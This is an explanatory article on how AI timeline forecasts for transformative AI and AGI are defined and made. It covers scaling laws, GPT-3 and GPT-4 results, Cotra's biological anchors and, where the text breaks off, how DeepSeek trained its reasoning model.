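# AI progress from GPT-3 to reasoning models and its effect on timelines for transformative AI

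## What is an AI timeline, and what counts as transformative AI?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given milestone, such as doing most office work as well as people do. The most consequential milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People have made such forecasts for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

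AI timelines became less of a niche subject between 2020 and 2026. In that time, AI developers went from GPT-3, a program that continued the text a user gave it, to systems that work through hard problems in steps and carry out software projects lasting hours. Over roughly the same period, expert forecasts of human-level AI moved from the middle of the century towards the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The timing matters because it affects how long governments, companies and researchers have to prepare.

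### The systems and how people measure them

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by adding one likely piece after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random.

Pretraining gives those numbers useful values. Developers have the model predict each next piece of a very large body of text, and after every prediction they adjust the numbers slightly to make the right piece more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and some coding skill this way, though nobody programs these in. Further training teaches it to follow instructions.

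Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A model with twice as many adjustable numbers, trained on twice as much text, needs about four times the compute. Forecasters like training compute because it depends on chips and money, which outsiders can track. Sarma and colleagues consider it one of the few inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive value.

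A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks become less useful over time. The leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training text.

An agent is a language model given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats without a person directing each step. For example, a system acts as an agent when it opens a faulty program's files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, but a chatbot that only explains how to fix the program does not.

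### The milestones

The term transformative AI comes from a funder deciding what to spend money on. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a label for AI that would matter enormously, whether or not it resembled a human mind. Besides a short definition, which compares AI's effects to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he gave a more detailed test that AI can pass in any of three ways. The first is to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is to do the work that made up most full-time jobs or most wages worldwide in 2016, at a cost similar to that of employing people. The third is to be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to drive the transition itself. A system with large gaps in its abilities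 could therefore still qualify. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more common but looser term. It means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, but forecasters define "matches", "people" and "most" differently. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Even with that definition, people can dispute whether AGI already exists. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra disagreed with the writer Dean Ball's claim that the model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Her reason was that the model still could not do things such as run a vending machine at a profit.

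The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of experts, uses a stricter definition. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives an even stricter standard of top human performance.

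Some forecasters have mostly stopped using the term "AGI." The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces it with a series of narrower milestones that concern AI research itself. An Automated Coder can take over all the programming at an AI company, meaning that the company could remove its human programmers, give the AI 5% of its computing power, and go as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has "research taste," the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. It must do this as well as a staff of human researchers each as good as the company's best. A higher milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the group means by "AGI" in its charts.

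A series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 uses another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. Karnofsky used the same term for a much lower threshold, AI that performs most human professions as well as a typical person.

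| Milestone, least demanding first | When it has arrived | What the definition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Programming at an AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Programming and research at an AI company |
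| Transformative AI | AI changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Effect on the world, whatever abilities produce it |
| AGI | AI matches or beats people at most cognitive work | Cognitive work in general, with a threshold that varies by forecaster |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | All work, including physical work |

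Parts of this order are firm. A Superhuman AI Researcher must by definition also be an Automated Coder, and Karnofsky intended transformative AI to be, for the most part, less restrictive than AGI or HLMI. Where transformative AI falls relative to the two research milestones is a judgement call. Those milestones describe what a system can do inside one company, while transformative AI describes what happens in the wider world, and transformative AI could in principle come first by some other route.

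With milestones this far apart, two people can agree about the technology and still give dates decades apart. One may be predicting when machines will take over programming, which they expect soon, and the other when machines will take over plumbing and surgery, which they expect to take much longer. Their dates may also differ because one is predicting what AI will be able to do and the other when it will be used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between what AI can do, its deployment in the economy, and the transformation of society, and years could pass between one and the next.

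Wording alone seems able to produce a gap of the same size, so a date from a survey like this means little without the question that produced it. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI and also about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined answers put them about 70 years apart, at 2047 and 2116. In a later round of the survey, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises for Hungarian readers, the gap was still 56 years. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted, and that people who answered the other question had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

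Sarma and colleagues note that people who agree on definitions often still reach very different conclusions, even when they have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

### Timelines as probabilities

A proper timeline gives, for each year, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. Plotted on a graph, these chances form a curve that starts near zero and rises, called a cumulative distribution function. The median year is when the curve crosses 50%. The curve need not reach 100%, since the milestone may never arrive.

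Few people have such a curve in mind, so survey researchers have to construct it. Grace and colleagues got three points from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to them, and averaged the curves. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead), and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The median date for HLMI was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second, although the two questions are logically equivalent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that the fitting and averaging also involve judgement.

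Quoting only the median hides how uncertain a forecast is. Suppose that a forecaster in 2026 gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2080. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives within about four years, and the same chance that it arrives after 2080 or never. A newspaper that reported her forecast as "AGI in 2045" would leave out both possibilities and suggest two decades of warning.

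Now suppose an impressive new system persuades her that a fast route is twice as likely as she had thought. Her new figures are 40% by 2030, 50% by 2044 and 80% by 2080. Her median is only one year earlier, but the probability of AGI by 2030, which is what matters to a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI this decade, has doubled. If she had instead moved to 20% by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2080, her median would have been nine years earlier with no change in the 2030 probability.

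A forecaster's median also moves later as years pass without AGI. Suppose she keeps her original forecast, 2030 ends without AGI, and she learns nothing else. She had placed 20% on the years up to 2030, which leaves 80%. Half of that is 40%, so her new median is the year by which her original forecast reached 60%. A straight line between her figures for 2045 and 2080 puts that year at about 2057, twelve years later than before. Her median moved because she ruled out the years that had passed, not because she became more sceptical about the technology.

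The lopsided shape in this example is realistic. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a forecast with its 10% point in 2027 and its 90% point in 2085.

### Conditions

Many forecasts are conditional, but people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat them. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns such as those caused by government intervention. The group considered this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. It also admitted that it had been unclear about this before, because its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns while some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none.

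The difference can be large. Suppose the invented forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody deliberately slows AI down. She gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody does, and a 5% chance if somebody does. Her overall chance is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. She could truthfully publish either 30% or 20%, and a reader who compared her 30% with someone else's 20% might see a disagreement where there is none.

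A different condition is "if it arrives before 2100". This one removes the futures in which the milestone comes very late or never, and so it pulls the median earlier. If the same forecaster gives AGI an 84% chance by 2100, her median on that condition falls where her original curve reaches 42%, or about 2041 instead of 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for dates in this form. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. By the panel's conditional median year, then, the plain chance of AGI is closer to 40% than to 50%. (The sum is rough, because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions.)

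### Groups of forecasters

A group's median can also change when nobody in the group has changed their mind. If five people have individual medians of 2030, 2035, 2045, 2055 and 2070, the group's median is 2045. If the last two leave and two people with medians of 2032 and 2034 join, the group's median drops to 2034. The headline would be that experts had brought their forecasts forward by eleven years.

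This problem arises in real surveys. Grace and colleagues invited authors from two AI conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, and got about four times as many participants the second time. They checked whether the wider pool had shifted opinion and found no notable effect. A slower change may be harder to correct for. Leading AI companies now publish less in those conferences and journals, so the survey probably reaches too few of their researchers, according to Portfolio. The cleanest remedy is to survey the same people again. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, it compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part both times.

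Forecasters fall into several groups. Surveyed researchers publish at the main AI conferences and know the technology, but most have no particular practice in forecasting. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term political and economic events, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cautions that this skill may not carry over to a radically new technology decades away. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. They provide a running record on one fixed question, but the participants seem to be unusually interested in AI, and 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition of AGI too strict because it requires robotics and too lax because it doesn't require long projects. Modellers, such as the AI Futures Project, turn assumptions about computing power, research staff and benchmark trends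 into equations, so critics can change an assumption and see how the forecast date changes. The project says that only some of the values in its model are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have investors to persuade.

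## What did GPT-3 and GPT-4 change in the forecasts?

To use spending on chips to predict when transformative AI will arrive, a forecaster has to know how much AI improves with more computing power. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, a team based mainly at OpenAI, measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters, or adjustable numbers, to 1.5 billion, and compared how well the models predicted text.

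### The scaling laws

Their measure was the loss. When a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), it gives some probability to the token that follows. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over text that the model did not train on, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it an 18% chance would have a loss of about 1.7.

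When the researchers made the best use of each compute budget, the loss L followed a power law in the compute C:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The exponent is small, so the returns diminish. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Forecasters cared about the law because it was so regular. It held while compute grew a hundred-million-fold, and design details such as the number of layers hardly mattered.

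Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so extra text uses up the budget just as extra parameters do, and larger models learn more from each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this split looks wrong at first, since doubling the text lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters does.

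Nobody could explain why the law held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats such laws as local fits to experimental data, with slopes that differ from one setting to another. Kaplan and colleagues expected theirs to fail eventually, because two of their equations contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a figure they thought could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Beyond that point, the recommended amount of text is too small to support the predicted loss. They also warned that it was still unknown whether a lower loss makes a model better at useful tasks.

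### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI ran a large version of that test within months. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) traces the decision to scale up to experiments in which larger versions of GPT-2 did better than smaller ones. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb above gives its training compute as 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. This is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of the point at which Kaplan and colleagues expected the power law to break down. Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it.

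GPT-3 also changed how people used language models. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a model for each task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could put examples in the prompt instead, without changing the model's parameters. If the prompt contained several English sentences with their French translations, followed by another English sentence, the model would continue with a French translation. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contains several examples. GPT-3's prompt could fit 10 to 100 examples for most tasks.

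On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86% with several, against a previous record of 68%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, its score rose from 64% with no examples to 71% with several, which beat fine-tuned systems that also couldn't consult documents. It answered 65% of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, correctly, while the average applicant scored 57%. It did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another and on some reading-comprehension tests. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a story, it scored 79%, while people score about 96%.

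The arithmetic results drew interest because GPT-3 had no built-in calculator. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes also included failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. *Language Model Behavior*, a 2023 review, weakens that conclusion somewhat. It reports that models' accuracy at arithmetic closely tracks how often the numbers appear in text, so GPT-3 probably relied on familiarity with the numbers even for sums it had never seen.

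The comparison with smaller models matters most for forecasting. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and solved at most 10% of every other kind of arithmetic problem. So arithmetic skill appeared fairly abruptly between 13 and 175 billion parameters, while loss fell along a smooth curve. Someone who had that curve in January 2020 could have predicted GPT-3's loss quite well, but not its ability to add three-digit numbers.

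### From size to dates

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen used these results to argue for the hypothesis that simple neural networks, trained at a large enough scale on varied enough data, can produce general intelligence without further conceptual breakthroughs. If that is right, the date of AGI depends largely on how much compute it requires and when somebody will be able and willing to pay for it.

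In 2020 the answer to the second part seemed to be "soon". Gwern cited an estimate of about $5 million for training GPT-3, and noted that its compute was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. He thought models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. That was a lot for a university department but little for a large company or a government.

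His argument also needs a link between loss and ability, which he explained by describing what a model learns during training. It first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together. Each of these steps greatly improves its predictions, but later improvements are tiny. For example, always picking the right pronoun for "Janelle", rather than guessing between "he" and "she", lowers a model's loss (measured here in bits) by less than 0.02 bits per character on average. By his figures, people predict English text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character. To predict as well as people do, a model would have to know, for example, that ice cream in a freezer does not melt and which characters in a story are dead. In his view, the last small reductions in loss therefore require most of what we call intelligence.

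Gwern admitted that this argument had never convinced him before GPT-3, because it felt like a magic trick. He thought training might need more text than exists, or that the model might keep refining surface details forever. He changed his mind because the approach had worked. However, he overstated the improvement when he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss. His figure for GPT-2 is in bits, while his figure for GPT-3 comes from a formula in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter. He wrote that he did not know what a model could do with a further thousandfold increase in compute, and that as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

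### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the missing numbers. She did most of the work on her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, between May 2019 and July 2020, so the draft was nearly finished when GPT-3 came out. In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said she counted AI as transformative if it made economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25.

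Of the four inputs to Cotra's method, the hardest to estimate is the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used biology as a guide. She assumed that the human brain does very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a transformative model would need to do about as many. She then used scaling laws to estimate how much training data a model of that size would need.

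The answer also depends on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is how long a model has to work before it gets useful feedback. For predicting text this is about a second, since the next token shows at once whether the prediction was good. For learning to master a new skill it might be hours or longer, and each training example then takes thousands of times more compute. Her central estimate was several hours.

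She based other anchors directly on biological computation instead of on a neural network. For a low estimate, she used the 10²⁴ operations a brain does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, at 10¹⁵ operations a second. For a very high one, she used the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations. She spread her probability over the anchors, with most of it between these extremes.

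The remaining inputs determine when anyone can afford the training run. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double about every two and a half years. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that companies would spend much more on their largest training runs until that spending became too large a share of the economy to keep growing so fast.

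A simplified version shows how these inputs produce a date. Suppose that a transformative model takes 10³³ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, an illustrative number. The largest training run costs $10 million in 2020, and spending doubles every two years. Compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every two and a half years. "Effective compute" in the table is dollars times FLOP per dollar times the gain from algorithms.

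| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10 million | 10¹⁷ | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| 2030 | $320 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 16 | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | $10 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 256 | 7 × 10³¹ |
| 2043 | $29 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 590 | 10³³ |

The training run would become affordable in 2043. If the requirement were a thousand times higher, at 10³⁶ FLOP, the date would be about 2051. Cotra repeated this calculation for the whole range of possible requirements, which gave her a probability for each year. Her median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. Her model forecast when somebody could afford to train such a system, but building it could take longer.

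The forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute but far too low on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. In the simplified version of the forecast, tripling algorithmic efficiency every year moves the date from 2043 to 2032. Cotra had written in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

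### Her 2022 update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August, Cotra (2022) brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and now put the probability that it would arrive by 2030 at 15%.

Her top-ranked reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. She had originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then develop AI that automates everything else. In her example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, having AI systems at the start that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

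This also made her second reason plausible. An AI that speeds up AI research may not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and could be developed by training on code, where feedback is quick. So in her new forecast she gave less weight to long training horizons, which require more compute, and more to the possibility that a model like GPT-3, scaled up to around the size of a brain, would be enough.

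Several smaller changes pointed the same way:

- Her report had treated spending and research progress as fixed trends, but profitable AI products would attract more investment and speed both up.
- Deep learning had gone two more years without hitting a wall. She had already put an 80% chance on the scaling of 2020 methods working, so this moved her only a little.
- Progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted.
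- She had underestimated what a dollar of compute bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, which on its own moves the date in the simplified version about two and a half years earlier.

Cotra also had reasons to move her forecast later. Language models had found fewer commercial uses than she expected. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which corrected Kaplan and colleagues by showing that training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A model as large as the one Cotra had in mind would therefore need more data than she had assumed. One reader of her update pointed out that her report's median model already needed 22 trillion data points, while an outside estimate put publicly available training text at about 3.2 trillion tokens.

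Only part of this shift came from watching AI improve. Her top two reasons concerned which abilities would be enough for transformative AI, and she could in principle have thought of both in 2020. She described the changes as gradual and her numbers as volatile. She also acknowledged social pressure, since most of her friends expected AI soon and nearly all the criticism she had heard for two years was that her timelines were too long. The update came out about four months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release did not influence it.

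### Loss, ability and the choice of anchor

People who rejected this way of forecasting mostly accepted the scaling curves. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist agreed in 2021 that more compute would keep lowering the loss, but argued that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would more reliably produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but this improvement would lead to little, and they would remain weak at reasoning compared with their other abilities.

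Brown and colleagues had worried that the falling loss might reflect only trivial features of the training text, but they found that performance improved with it across a broad range of tasks. The strongest evidence comes from the made-up tasks. GPT-3 could recover a word with random symbols inserted between its letters 67% of the time when the prompt gave examples, and 8% of the time when it didn't. Such puzzles are unlikely to appear much in ordinary text, so the model seems to have learned the task from the prompt. However, it could hardly ever spell a reversed word forwards, however many examples the prompt gave.

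Cotra did not think few-shot learning proved much. A bilingual person who sees two sentences with their translations immediately knows to translate the next one, so a model that does the same has shown only that it can learn something people learn in seconds. She wanted to see a system learn something that takes a person hours, such as playing an unfamiliar video game, and by 2022 she had not seen this. Gwern took the same results as evidence that the model was learning how to learn. They agreed that scaling worked but disagreed about whether the hard part of intelligence had started to appear.

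Critics also questioned the anchors themselves, asking why the brain's computation should be a guide to a neural network's. A commenter on Cotra's update called applying GPT-3's scaling law to AGI a shaky best guess, since brains have quite different learning curves and a future design would have its own. He was also puzzled that Chinchilla would be a reason to expect transformative AI later, since DeepMind had found a way to reach a given loss with less compute.

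Whether Chinchilla raised or lowered the estimated compute for transformative AI depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra fixed the size of the model, based on the brain, and then estimated how much data a model of that size needs. Chinchilla raised the data estimate, which raised the compute estimate too. A forecaster who fixed the loss instead would conclude that the required compute had fallen. Biology doesn't determine which choice is right, and this seems to be the strongest reason to call the biological anchors arbitrary.

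They do less damage than one might expect, however. In the simplified version, everything together grows about two and a half times a year, so a requirement that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only about two and a half years. But the anchors of 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ are 17 factors of ten apart, which is over 40 years of growth even if spending could keep doubling throughout, and it couldn't. Cotra's method could establish that transformative AI within a few decades did not require absurd assumptions, but it was much less able to distinguish 2040 from 2050.

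### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and let anyone use it for free. To make it, OpenAI took a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which improved on GPT-3, and trained it further to hold a conversation, using people's ratings of its answers. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 but kept the model's size and training compute secret.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported results on exams written for people. According to OpenAI, the percentiles in the table compare the models with human test-takers.

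| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for law school entry | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE quantitative, for graduate school entry | 147 (about 25th) | 163 (about 80th) |
| AP Calculus BC, a school exam marked 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature, marked 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
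| Codeforces, competitive programming | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 70% | 86% |

GPT-4's bar exam score made the headlines, but it held up worst of the model's reported scores. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the reported 90th percentile seemed to come from a comparison with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed in July, so they score lower than candidates in general. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it would be at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it would be at about the 15th percentile among those who passed. He also questioned how the essays had been graded.

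The correction affects the comparison with lawyers much more than the comparison between models. Even if the essay marks were somewhat generous, the rise from 213 points to 298 was large. Forecasters interested in the rate of progress should have paid more attention to that gap than to the percentile. Exams also favor language models because they reward broad recall and use short, self-contained questions, unlike most of a lawyer's work. On competitive programming, where the problems are new, GPT-4 was still near the bottom in March 2023.

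According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI could therefore forecast at least one useful skill as well as the loss, though it said some other abilities remained hard to predict.

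### Two pioneers change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 both said they expected human-level AI much sooner than they had before.

Hinton left Google that spring, and told the *New York Times* in May that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The same week he posted on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He explained his reasons to *MIT Technology Review*. For decades he had tried to make neural networks more like the brain, assuming this would improve them. Now he suspected that they might already have the better way of learning. The brain has around 100 trillion connections and a large language model had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person. Thousands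 of copies of a model can also learn different things and share them instantly, which brains can't do.

This argument gives a reason to expect that AI can overtake people, but it contains no rate of progress, so the range of 5 to 20 years does not follow from it. The comparison of facts per connection is also less favourable to AI than it looks, because GPT-4 needed vastly more text than a person reads in a lifetime. Hinton knew this, and answered that a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, as GPT-3 had shown.

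Bengio put more weight on the speed of AI progress. In April 2023 he wrote on his blog that he had signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models because progress had unexpectedly sped up and machines could now pass for people in conversation. He said he would not have signed it a year earlier. In July he told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. In a later essay he wrote that he had not faced the risks sooner because researchers want to feel good about their work.

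### New information or wider attention?

Much of what surprised people in 2023 had been public since 2020. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that the GPT-3 paper came out "to no fanfare" and that the usual reaction was to scoff at training such an expensive model for moderate gains on benchmarks. Gwern had disagreed with the scoffers, so he had an interest in telling it that way, but his original essay made the same complaint within months of the paper. Hinton did notice, and that essay quotes his joke that, extrapolating from GPT-3, the answer to life, the universe and everything is just 4.398 trillion parameters.

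Little about ChatGPT was new to someone who had used the models available to developers earlier in 2022. It was easier to talk to, and millions of people tried it. That was a good reason for newspapers and parliaments to start taking an interest in AI, but a weak reason for specialists to change their forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive.

GPT-4 showed that another large investment had produced another large gain, which nobody could be sure of beforehand. How far this should have moved a forecaster depends on how likely she already thought scaling was to work. Cotra had given it an 80% chance, so even complete proof could only have raised that to 100%, multiplying the probability by 1.25. Someone who had given it 20% could have raised their probability fivefold on the same evidence. GPT-4 should therefore have moved people who doubted scaling the most. This roughly matches what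 happened in 2023, when researchers who had expected human-level AI to take many decades made some of the largest changes to their forecasts. Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys and on Metaculus also moved earlier in this period.

Some of those doubters could have changed their forecasts in 2020, when the scaling curves and GPT-3's results were published. But waiting may have been reasonable, because Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected their scaling law to break down by about three times GPT-3's compute. A careful reader in 2020 could therefore have thought the trend was about to end, and GPT-4 was better evidence than GPT-3 that it had not.

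People who agreed about scaling still had to choose which milestone to forecast. In a 2023 interview quoted in *The case for AGI by 2030*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was asked when AI would reach something like human level, and he said it depended on the threshold. He thought a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. GPT-4 could already do something close to that, and it is a far lower threshold than the one Cotra was trying to forecast, which was tenfold faster economic growth.

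## How do reasoning models work, and why did they count as evidence?

By late 2024, people who followed AI were arguing about whether pretraining had begun to give diminishing returns, in the sense that more compute no longer brought abilities that mattered. Measured by a model's loss, returns had always diminished, since under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss only slightly.

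In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote that companies could not get much further by training bigger versions of the same design on more data, as they had from 2019 to 2023. The foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests made of puzzles that people find easy. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 5% in 2024.

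The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, benchmark scores began rising faster in early 2024. He finds this ironic because people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall. A likely explanation is that companies had begun to scale reinforcement learning as well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that companies mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and added reinforcement learning in 2024.

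### Training on checkable answers

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time.

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model but revealed little about how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters and turned it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions during this stage. Each training step went as follows:

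1. The researchers gave the model 32 questions in subjects such as maths, coding and logic, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differed.
3. A program checked the final answers. It compared maths answers with the known result and ran code against a set of tests. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. The model also earned a reward for laying out its answer in the required format.
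4. The training software worked out how much better or worse each answer had done than the other answers to the same question. This number is the answer's advantage.
5. The software adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

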